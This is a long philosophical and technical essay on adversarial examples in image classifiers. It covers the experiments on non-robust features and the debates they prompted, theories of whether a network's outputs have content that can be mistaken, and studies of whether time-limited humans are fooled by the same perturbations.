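A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered pictures withstood nearly half of the smaller attacks, while one trained the same way on the originals withstood almost none. Much of the vulnerability must therefore come from the pictures themselves. Training on the filtered pictures still gave much less protection than adversarial training does, partly because the protection carried over poorly to new pictures.

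Most of the fall in ordinary accuracy, from 95.3% to 85.4%, seems to come from rebuilding the pictures rather than from giving up useful patterns. The control pictures, which kept the features of an ordinary network, also led to a fall, to 87.7%. The team therefore needed another experiment to show that the non-robust features are useful.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

This time they used an ordinary network and perturbed each training picture until the network gave it a label they had chosen. They then changed the picture's label to match. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a frog was labeled "frog" in the new training set, although it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

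In one version of the experiment, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they gave every picture the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs were labelled "frog". They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as dogs, turtles and insects. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
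|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To see why the new networks' success is informative, imagine an apprentice learning to sort letters by country. Each letter has a printed stamp and a watermark too faint for most people to notice. The teacher replaces every watermark with another country's and tells the apprentice that the letter comes from that country. If the apprentice then sorts ordinary letters well, the watermarks must indicate where letters come from, because random blemishes in the paper would have taught him nothing.

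An older explanation, that networks had overfitted to noise in their training pictures, predicts that the new networks should fail, because perturbations that exploited accidents in the first network's training would not help a second network recognize ordinary dogs and frogs. The patterns are also not specific to one set of test pictures. On a separate test set that Recht and colleagues had built to resemble CIFAR-10, the new networks also did well, with 55% correct after training on random labels and 44% after training on shifted ones.

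The version with shifted labels is the harder test. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs frogs, even in ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave ordinary pictures the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%. When the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. Those perturbations presumably contained few useful invisible patterns, so the new network learned from what people can see.

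### Why different networks share their mistakes

If the invisible patterns are in the data, networks trained on different samples of the same kind of picture should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that alters those patterns will then fool all the networks, often in the same way, because a pattern that predicts "frog" for one network predicts it for the others.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five designs on the pictures with shifted labels, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from those pictures were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, but they found the same relationship when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

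This account fits the 2013 experiments less well. The smallest changes that fooled one network had little effect on another, trained on different digits, until the team enlarged the changes. If both networks used the same patterns, the changes should have transferred more easily. Perhaps the search for the smallest change found weaknesses specific to the first network, and the enlarged versions also disturbed patterns that both networks used.

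Schmidt and colleagues had found that resisting attacks takes more training data. Ilyas and colleagues think this follows from their own view, because a network that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures. They are more critical of the linear explanation, and point out that less linear networks have not proved more robust.

### Replies and disagreements

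*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of comments and replies that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Several commenters had repeated or extended the experiments, and they disagreed mostly about how to interpret the results.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to make adversarial examples that exploit faults in one classifier rather than real patterns in the data. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and wrote that their own findings do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. They also treated the result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the examples without useful patterns were the ones that failed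 to transfer. Their title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore overstates their claim that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable.

Gabriel Goh's comment *Robust Feature Leakage* raised a possible flaw in the experiment with random labels. A perturbation towards "frog" might slightly strengthen features that people can see, such as greenness, and a new network could learn from those. Goh showed that this can happen, though it accounted for only a small amount of accuracy. This effect can't explain the results with shifted labels, where the visible features are strongly associated with the wrong answer.

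Eric Wallace made a more basic objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He argued that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without perturbations, as long as the labels come from a network trained on correct ones. Suppose that network labels a brown dog on grass as a deer. A second network trained on this wrong label can still learn that deer are often brown and stand on grass. The wrong labels pass on some of what the first network learned, a process called distillation.

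Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their experiment was a kind of distillation, but replied that it could have passed on only the features, because the method also worked between networks of different designs. The shifted labels make this reply convincing. The wrong label in the deer example depends on what the dog looks like, whereas the experiment labeled every dog "frog" regardless of its appearance, so the first network could pass on what it had learned about frogs only through the perturbation.

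Other doubts concern what a non-robust feature is. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, distinguished ensembles from containments. An ensemble combines many patterns, each of little use alone, into one that predicts the label, like the faint specks in the panda example. A containment mixes a good feature with a useless one. For example, a network might measure "pandahood" by adding the darkness of the eye patches to a random pattern of static. The patches would make this measure useful, but the static would make it easy to disrupt.

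A containment meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, but calling it a pattern that people can't see would be misleading, because people can easily see its useful part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their definition but answered that their second experiment rules out containments as the whole explanation. If they were, an attacker would alter the static and leave the patches alone, so a new network would learn to look for static, which doesn't help it recognize ordinary pandas.

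The title of Gorton and Lewis's 2025 paper replaces "features" with "superposition", but the two explanations may be compatible. If each network had its own peculiar overlaps between stored features, it would be hard to explain how a second network could learn about ordinary frogs from the perturbations. But Stevinson and colleagues' results on an artificial task suggest that patterns in the data can give separate networks nearly the same overlaps. Superposition could then explain how an attack works inside a network, and the data could explain why it works on so many networks.

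### Shortcuts that people can see

Networks also rely on some patterns that people can see but would give less weight. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture. Such a network might label a picture of a cat "elephant" if the cat had an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. The researchers also found that networks trained on a version of ImageNet they had made without the usual texture information were more accurate on images with some kinds of corruption.

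Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it works on the training and test data but fails elsewhere. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, compares shortcuts to the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading subtle cues from his trainer. One of Boge's examples is a network that scored better than people at a computer version of pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the flippers on the screen did not influence the network. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a high-scoring switch. This would not work on a real pinball machine, which would stop the game after a few strong nudges.

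A shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, fails when the surroundings change, even if no attacker has altered the picture. The invisible patterns still worked on ordinary pictures that the networks had never seen, and failed when someone deliberately reversed them. Training that rewards any successful prediction produces both kinds of weakness, but removing one doesn't necessarily remove the other.

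### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether science should also use patterns that people can't see, if networks can predict labels from them. Buckner connects this question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction".

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, and if we extend that pattern, we should expect emeralds to be blue after *t*. The evidence fits both patterns equally well, yet nobody takes the prediction of blue emeralds seriously.

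Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with, so it can't justify preferring "green". Someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for things that are blue before *t* or green after it, would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

W. V. Quine offered a less arbitrary reason. Evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust those similarities. By this standard, non-robust features are unnatural because nobody can see them. But Quine also thought that a mature science would gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever gives the most successful theories. Buckner suggests that neural networks might reach such features by a different route, because they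 do not begin with our evolved sense of similarity.

Buckner's main example is protein folding, in which scientists try to predict the shape a chain of amino acids will take. The first version of AlphaFold, a neural network system, did better than the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks succeed at this by finding "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints, like the non-robust features in photographs, may be complex, predictive and hard for people to grasp.

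### Lens flares and the Gibbs overshoot

The experiments with wrong labels show that non-robust features are not just noise. Buckner warns against concluding that they must be real properties of the things in the pictures, because a pattern can also be an artefact produced by the processing of a signal. One example is lens flare, the bright discs that may appear across a photograph when the camera points towards the sun. The discs help predict where the sun is and how strong it is, but they are not in the sky, and another lens would have produced different ones.

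Artefacts can arise in a person's own vision. While working in Germany, Buckner liked to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine, with a jagged shape spreading across his field of view. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the shape predicted perfectly that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

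The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Suppose the signal jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. With five waves, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after each upward jump before it settles near 1. With 125 waves, the peak comes 25 times closer to the jump but is still about 1.18 high. This narrow overshoot remains however many waves the engineer adds, and it marks the jump's location very well even though it misrepresents the signal's height.

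Whether such a spike is useful depends on the purpose. In the version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner imagines a doctor analysing the electrical signal from a patient's heart. The doctor could use the spikes to locate the beats when measuring the rhythm, but using them to set a pacemaker's voltage could lead to a serious mistake.

A pattern that people cannot see may still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so a patch of plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird. Buckner counts the extra colours as real patterns in the plumage, although most people will never see them. An invisible pattern in panda photographs might be real, like the plumage colours, or an artefact, like the lens flare, and we cannot tell which from the high accuracy of a network that uses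 it.

### How to tell an artefact from a real feature

The most general of Buckner's three proposals for making progress is to sort non-robust features into types and find out what produces each. Researchers did this for the checkerboard patterns that often spoiled pictures from early image-generating networks. Once they had traced the patterns to the size of the steps in which the network built up the picture, they could reduce the patterns. Buckner would treat Goh's containments as unwanted artefacts, comparable to "grue", because a more reliable feature can always replace them. Ensembles may be worth keeping.

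Another is triangulation, which he takes from sociology. No single survey method is fully trustworthy, so sociologists ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that recurs. Similarly, a feature that appears under many different learning methods is less likely to be an artefact of one method. It is hard to know what to vary, though, since methods that look different may share the setting that produces the artefact.

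Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which makes it somewhat less likely that the patterns come from one network's design. But the networks in the experiments with wrong labels all learned in much the same way, by adjusting their weights to match labels on photographs, so the patterns could be an artefact of that method. They could also be an artefact of the photographs themselves, for instance of the way cameras record fur. Testing that would require varying the cameras.

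Buckner's remaining proposal is to test whether a pattern is real by intervening. Taking medicine for the migraine would make the jagged shape disappear and leave the forest as it was, which shows that the shape was not part of the forest. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by changing its interaction fingerprint, the fingerprint would probably be real. He adds that this test may be too strict for some sciences. With photographs, the intervention has to be on the animal, for example by clipping its fur and taking a new photograph, because editing a picture doesn't change the panda, whether the edit alters the invisible pattern or paints over the eye patches.

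In the published version, Buckner replaces intervention with a proposal about explanation. People want explanations they can grasp, but they also want them to be precise and accurate, to fit with other theories, and to hold when background conditions change. A feature that nobody can grasp might meet the other criteria well enough to be worth using. This is sensible advice about when to rely on a feature, but it is less useful than intervention for finding out whether the feature is an artefact, because intervention provides a test that some features would fail.

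### Proxies for concepts

Boge asks what a network has acquired when it succeeds by using such patterns. He uses a fairly undemanding account of concepts, which allows that some animals have them. On this account, a concept is a representation that stays stable from one use to the next, can change with experience, and combines with other meaningful representations. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot that could tell whether two objects matched in colour or shape, even if it had never seen them.

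He argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead. A proxy serves the same function as a concept within some range of tasks but fails in some task outside it. In one study he cites, Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that were active where it drew trees. As they switched off more of these units, fewer trees appeared in the pictures. When the network drew scenes, those units served the function that a concept of a tree might serve for a painter.

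Other units in the same network produced greyish-violet smudges. A person learning what bedrooms contain would not conclude that they contain smudges as well as beds and lamps. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned correlations between pixels and had no concept of a bed as an object.

Boge thinks adversarial examples also suggest, though perhaps more weakly, that networks lack concepts. Networks trained to resist one kind of attack often fail against another, such as simulated snow, and heavier snow does not always cause more errors. Boge finds it far-fetched to reply that the networks have alien concepts. He compares the network to a police officer who lets an escaped convict pass because the man has put on a little make-up. We would suspect something was wrong with the officer before we credited him with alien concepts.

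The comparison assumes that the change is as slight for the network as it is for us, and the experiments with wrong labels cast doubt on that. If two men exchange coats of the same colour, a human onlooker may notice nothing, but a police dog that recognises people by smell may follow the wrong man. The dog isn't defective, and smell is usually an excellent guide. Similarly, a perturbation that is tiny in pixel values may make a large change to the patterns that a network uses. Being fooled by small changes is therefore weaker evidence that a network has no concepts, but this doesn't affect the evidence of the smudges.

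Boge worries most about networks that predict well by using a real pattern for which scientists have no concept. Scientists would then have the prediction without understanding it. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem because the network, unlike the horse Clever Hans, really has the ability it appears to have. The problem is worse if networks have only proxies for concepts, because they could not explain the patterns they use.

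### Information without understanding

The main consequence for the argument from missing meaning is that a perturbation can carry information about the label. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco wrote that the network in the panda example had learned spurious correlations, but correlations that let a new network label ordinary pictures it has never seen are not spurious in the usual sense. The network may be fooled because it uses different information from people.

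The experiments with wrong labels are also good evidence for two steps in the reconstructed argument of those who think that nothing matters to a network: that training can settle on similarities that would never matter to a living thing, and that perturbations change those similarities. Quine's reply to Goodman adds a reason why animals might notice more dependable similarities, since ancestors that noticed the wrong ones tended to die. But that process selects for successful vision, whether or not anything matters to the animal now. An engineer could select in a similar way by keeping the networks that resisted attacks and discarding the rest.

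Critics who say that networks do not understand their labels can accept the experiments too. A network that relies on faint specks has evidence about the label but may still lack the knowledge of solid objects that these critics think protects people. They would still have to show that this knowledge protects people, who might resist adversarial examples only because they can't see the specks.

Something can carry information without having content. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken, as a fire alarm's beep can. If the altered photograph really does contain a pattern typical of gibbons, the network's answer is an error only if it is about the animal, and the experiments don't show what the answer is about.

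## The view that a network's outputs have content, fixed from outside it

Anyone who says that GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda assumes that its answer can be wrong, as a smoke alarm's beep can. They then have to explain what standard the answer failed to meet and where that standard comes from. Some philosophers look for the standard's source outside the network, in what causes its states, how it learned, or how people use it.

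### How a state can be wrong

The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it, but this makes mistakes impossible. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, gives the example of a system that mistakes a horse for a cow in poor visibility. A horse caused the state, so on this proposal the state is about a horse and the system has made no mistake.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and credits it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Suppose a network answers "panda" both to pandas and to a photograph of a gibbon with the right perturbation. Then "panda" means "panda or perturbed gibbon", so the network is right both times.

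The same thing happens with any classifier. Let *A* be the set of all inputs for which the network outputs "panda". If an output is about whatever causes it, "panda" means "this input belongs to *A*". The network outputs "panda" only for members of *A*, so that output is always correct, even when the input is an adversarial example.

The proposal also leaves open which cause determines the content of an output. A panda helps cause the network's answer, but so do the light from its fur, the camera's sensor, the file of pixel values and the network's early layers. Piccinini raises this problem for a flower and the brain of someone looking at it. It matters for classifiers because attackers often change only the file, so "gibbon" could be true of the pixel values and false of the animal.

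One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, an idea that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces to the philosopher Dennis Stampe. This excludes the horse seen in poor visibility, and perhaps imperceptible perturbations too. But the repair needs a definition of normal conditions. Defining them as the conditions in which the network is right assumes the standard that the repair was meant to explain. If they are just the common conditions, then graffiti on a stop sign is normal in some cities, and the repair wouldn't exclude the errors it causes there.

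### The stop sign detector and property S

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) takes the externalist view that content depends on facts outside the system. It begins with Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. With different training examples, the same initial network could have become a program that assesses political views.

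Cappelen and Dever therefore look at where SmartCredit came from. Its designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. They compare this to Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to whatever it was first given to, through the chain of speakers who passed it on. Someone who has heard of Marco Polo, and believes only that he invented spaghetti, has a false belief about Marco Polo, not a true one about whoever did invent it. Similarly, SmartCredit's scores could get their subject from the assessors' scores, and so be about credit risk even when they are wrong about Lucie.

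In Kripke's theory, speakers intend to refer to whatever earlier speakers meant, but SmartCredit presumably has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever respond by removing the parts of such theories that apply only to people and keeping a more abstract version that could also cover machines.

They discuss adversarial examples late in the book, while examining a rival view they call No-Content-Just-Evidence. On this view, a program named StopSignDetector blinks a light when shown a photograph of a stop sign, but the blinking isn't about anything. People can treat it as evidence of a stop sign, much as they treat wet pavement as evidence of rain.

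Cappelen and Dever object that we don't know whether the light is good evidence of stop signs. We know only that StopSignDetector responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call *S* and which is perhaps too complicated for any person to grasp. Most of the stop sign photographs used in training had *S*, and most of the others didn't, but this doesn't guarantee that *S* will indicate stop signs in other photographs. A perturbation removes *S* but leaves the stop sign in the picture. Two networks trained on the same pictures can also respond to different properties, so that one blinks at a new photograph and the other doesn't.

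Cappelen and Dever add that someone who does without content can't call the result a misclassification. On that rival view, the perturbation has only revealed what the machine was tracking all along. Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that external factors determine what an output is about, so it can be wrong.

They don't consider this argument conclusive, and part of it seems too strong. They describe the match between *S* and stop signs in the training pictures as a coincidence that gives us no reason to rely on the detector in new cases. But engineers routinely test classifiers on photographs not used in training. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues with wrongly labelled pictures also suggest that such patterns, whether real features or artefacts, help predict the labels of pictures outside the training set.

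An evidence theorist can even say how much damage an attacker does. Suppose one street photograph in twenty contains a stop sign, and the light blinks for 98% of those and 1% of the rest. When it blinks, the probability that the photograph contains a stop sign is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 84\%$$

Suppose an attacker alters a tenth of the photographs that contain no stop sign so that the light always blinks for them. The light then blinks for 10.9% of all photographs without a sign, and the probability that a photograph contains a sign when the light blinks drops to about 32%. The light is now much weaker evidence of a stop sign, and we can calculate this without calling any blink a mistake.

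The evidence view has more difficulty explaining why stop signs are relevant to the detector. The blinking is even better evidence of *S* than of stop signs, since no perturbation can separate the blinking from *S*. We choose to measure the detector against stop signs because we want to know about them. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a complete theory of when such outputs are reliable evidence would come close to a theory of content.

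Neuroscientists and philosophers have a similar dispute about brains. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises a paper by Krakauer and Ramsey, who argue that researchers can often explain behaviour just as well by treating a brain state as a link in a causal chain, without saying it represents anything.

### What training selected the network to track

A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping blood. Ruth Millikan used this idea of function to explain content in a 1984 book, and the resulting theories are called teleosemantics. In the version that Piccinini considers the most successful, a state's content is the information it has the function of carrying. A state is mistaken when it occurs without the thing it has the function of indicating, as when a frog's fly detector fires at a pellet.

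A state can serve its function without being right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react as if a predator were nearby when none is. A rabbit loses a few mouthfuls of grass when it reacts to a false alarm, but it loses its life when it fails to notice a fox. So most of its alarms could be false and still be about predators.

Teleosemantics also has trouble choosing between alternative contents. When a frog snaps at a fly, the signal from its eye might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. Philosophers have defended all three. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Karen Neander's account of toads, which favours the last. On that reading, a toad's signal isn't false when a pellet moves past, even though the pellet isn't food.

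This suggests that different parts of a classifier could have different standards of correctness. A unit in an early layer that responds to a pattern of faint specks might correctly indicate that the specks are there, even though the network's final answer, "gibbon", is wrong. The unit wouldn't have malfunctioned, but this wouldn't show that the network's answer was correct.

Evolution gives frogs functions by working on a population in which some animals leave more offspring than others. Training usually adjusts the weights of a single network, so it may not give the network functions in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that, on some prominent theories, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea's, learning can supply the history that functions require without natural selection.

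Training does answer the question about *S*. It kept the weights that respond to *S* because they lowered the loss, which they did because most photographs with *S* had been labeled "stop sign" by people who chose that label because they saw a stop sign. We can't explain why training kept those weights without mentioning the signs. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the detector has the function of tracking stop signs, and that it fails when the light stays dark in front of a perturbed sign.

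Someone could stop this explanation one step earlier and say that the network's function is only to match the labels. The two readings differ if the labellers make a consistent mistake. Suppose they labelled every red panda "panda", although red pandas belong to a different family from giant pandas. A network that learned to do the same would succeed at matching labels but fail at picking out giant pandas. GoogLeNet's answer of "gibbon" is wrong on either reading, because the people who supplied its labels would also have called the altered photograph "panda".

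### The vector grounding problem

Most recent work on content in neural networks concerns language models, which learn from text and seem to have even less contact with the world than image classifiers do. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The castaways can read its replies as English, but the octopus doesn't seem to be talking about coconuts.

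Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerned symbols, but language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how these lists could be about anything, and call this the vector grounding problem. In the final version of their paper, from February 2026, they answer with two conditions from teleosemantics. A system's states must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

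They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they have learned from others, some of whom have handled it. A language model learns from text that such people wrote.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. A next-word prediction only has to match the text, while a true answer about uranium also has to match the facts. They are more tentative about models without fine-tuning, but they think a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to represent the board.

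The causal chain from a panda to an image classifier is shorter, because light from the panda reaches the camera. But in a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in the pixels. GoogLeNet seems to have such a history, because it was trained on labels from people who had looked at the pictures.

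They also suggest that a network's states might have "alien" content that doesn't match any human concept. This is plausible for hidden layers, where nobody specified what the units should respond to. It is less plausible for GoogLeNet's final answers, since training compared each one directly with a label people had chosen.

Lyre's *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree and divides it into functional, social and causal kinds. A chess knight illustrates the functional kind, since it is a knight because of how the rules let it move, whatever it is made of. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's practices, and causal grounding from contact with the things themselves. Lyre judges that language models have decent functional, weak social and indirect causal grounding, and that the best evidence that they are grounded is that they develop models of the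 world.

GoogLeNet would probably have a different profile from a language model's. Its causal grounding is more direct, but its functional grounding is thin because it can't infer "animal" or "eats bamboo" from "panda". Lyre's scheme is useful for comparing systems, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is wrong. A weakly grounded answer can still be false, just as a rumour that has passed through ten people can misdescribe the original event.

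The proposal of Coelho Mollo and Millière has drawn several objections. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what a model gains from this kind of grounding if the grounding isn't evidence of understanding. An image classifier gains at least the possibility that its answers are about animals, and so can be wrong about them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues for considering a model's connection to the world together with the relations among its own states, which training on human language has organised.

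Theories that philosophers developed for animals may also not apply to neural networks. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, whose paper Sprevak and Fallon summarise, argue that AI researchers and cognitive scientists mean fundamentally different things by "representation", partly because the two fields treat misrepresentation differently. If they are right, showing that a network has "representations" in the AI researchers' sense doesn't settle whether it can be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that networks may need a theory of their own, but say that any such theory should explain how error is possible.

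### One stop sign under four theories

Eykholt and colleagues built a classifier that labeled a stop sign with black and white stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This example shows how much depends on which theory of content we choose.

| Theory | What the answer "45 mph limit" is about | Did the network err? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever makes the network give this answer, including stop signs with these stickers | No |
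| Teleosemantics | What training selected this answer to track, which is 45 mph signs | Yes |
| Interpreter-based theory | Whatever the people who use the network take it to be about | Yes, if they use it to read road signs |
| No content | Nothing, though people may treat it as evidence | No, but people who relied on it made a mistake |

The causal theory's conclusion is hard to believe, because it would mean that no classifier ever makes an error. Adding "in normal conditions" to the theory might change that conclusion, but only if someone can explain why stickers on a road sign aren't normal.

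On the interpreter-based theory, a network's answer gets its meaning from the people who use it, as a word does. Piccinini notes that "burro" means butter to Italian speakers and donkey to Spanish speakers. Suppose a city's cleaning department discovers that the classifier answers "45" whenever a stop sign has these stickers, and uses that answer to find signs that need cleaning. The answer is wrong for a driver, who takes it to mean a speed limit, but right for the cleaners, who take it to mean a sign with stickers on it. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, takes a similar position, arguing that meaning enters a machine only through the people who produce its data, set its targets and interpret its outputs.

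Teleosemantics gives a more stable answer, since the cleaners can't change how the network learned. But that answer depends entirely on the network's history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that the copy has the same internal organisation as the person but no evolutionary past, so its states have no content on the classical versions of teleosemantics. Shea accepts that a new Swampman wouldn't immediately have settled content.

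Similarly, suppose a random number generator produces, by chance, exactly the weights of the road sign classifier. This copy was never trained, so on this theory its answers aren't about road signs and can't be wrong about them. But it does the same arithmetic as the original, so the same stickers make it answer "45". The two networks are equally easy to fool, even though on this theory only the original has made a mistake.

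This is a strong reason to think that content, if history fixes it, doesn't explain why a network is vulnerable. The history does explain how the original network got its weights, but the explanation in terms of the loss and the training pictures already includes that history. Content instead lets us say that the original network failed at something, which is why anyone wants an explanation.

Piccinini would resist applying this conclusion to animals. When his dog Cinnamon licks his face because she is happy that he is home, he thinks the content of her brain state helps to explain the licking. He knows the objection that the physical state alone causes the behaviour. He replies that an animal's nervous system uses constant feedback from its body and surroundings to shape its own states, and that the content of those states is part of their power to track things and guide behaviour. This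 gives content a larger explanatory role in Cinnamon than in a classifier, which labels a file and gets no feedback on the result.

### Whose standard is it?

Enactivists can accept that the road sign classifier failed to meet a standard but deny that the standard was its own. Florin Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, presses a version of this objection against Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026). He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape predators. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry. A language model depends on human raters to reward its true answers, so in his view its connection to the world comes from them.

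Cojocariu's example of real grounding is a cat following a mouse. The cat tracks the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse stands out because the cat wants it. Cojocariu holds that this connection needs neither words nor representations, and that a child has something like it with cats before she learns the word "cat". Language then attaches to a connection that experience has built, whereas a model trained on text has only the language.

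The part about language doesn't apply directly to image classifiers, which learn from photographs, but the part about borrowing does, because people chose the labels, the pictures and the loss. Piccinini's account of function supports the enactivists to some extent. He ties the functions of body parts and tools to the goals of organisms, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On that account, a stop sign detector has a function because drivers want to survive. The detector itself isn't precarious, so it has nothing comparable at stake.

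A person can be mistaken by a standard that other people set. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Medical experts use "arthritis" only for ailments of the joints, so the patient is wrong, even though he had no part in setting that standard and may not know what it is. If other people can fix the content of his word, we can't conclude that a network's label lacks content just because other people set the standard for using it.

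An enactivist will answer that the patient goes to the doctor because his leg hurts and accepts the correction because he wants to know what is wrong with it. This is a real difference between him and the network, but it concerns significance, not content. Having a standard of its own also wouldn't keep the network from making mistakes, since the frog has one and still snaps at pellets.

Another commenter on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, asks what this implies about a PID controller, a simple device that holds a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers also tune its settings until it behaves successfully. If tuning is enough for content, many very simple devices have content. A teleosemanticist can accept this, as long as having content doesn't imply having a mind. But content is then a much smaller achievement than the critics of AI had in mind when they said that images mean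 nothing to networks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière see a bigger change in recent robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and records of their own movements. Some of a robot's visual states persist through training because they help it act successfully, so a state that misrepresents a cup as a bowl can lead to a failed grasp. This makes these robots more like the frog than any image classifier is. But engineers still decide which grasps count as successes, and the robot's survival doesn't depend on succeeding.

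## First dispute: are people and animals fooled in the same way?

If having needs, or understanding what one sees, protects against adversarial inputs, then people and animals should resist them. Someone who thinks networks fail because nothing matters to them could predict that a creature with something at stake will rarely be fooled or, more cautiously, that it will discover its mistakes and correct them. Someone who blames a lack of understanding would expect people to do well if they have time to use what they know about objects, which a brief glimpse may not allow.

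The mathematical explanations suggest that people and animals should be vulnerable too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on ordinary distortions such as random noise. People sometimes misread noisy pictures, so by this argument they should have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

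The view that networks respond to real patterns gives a reason to expect people to make some of the same errors as networks. If a perturbation towards "cat" contains a pattern that also occurs in photographs of cats, people who pick up even a trace of it should lean slightly towards "cat". Theories of content don't predict whether this happens, because they concern what makes an answer wrong, not how often wrong answers occur.

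### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

An attacker usually needs a network's weights to calculate which changes will fool it, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues therefore relied on transfer. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 of the 255 steps between black and white, more than 30 times the change to the panda. People could see the changes, but a person with time to look would generally still name the original animal.

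Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited further processing. They then pressed a button to say what the picture showed, for example a cat or a dog. Any blemish might make people less accurate, so the team also showed them pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, so that it no longer lined up with the animal.

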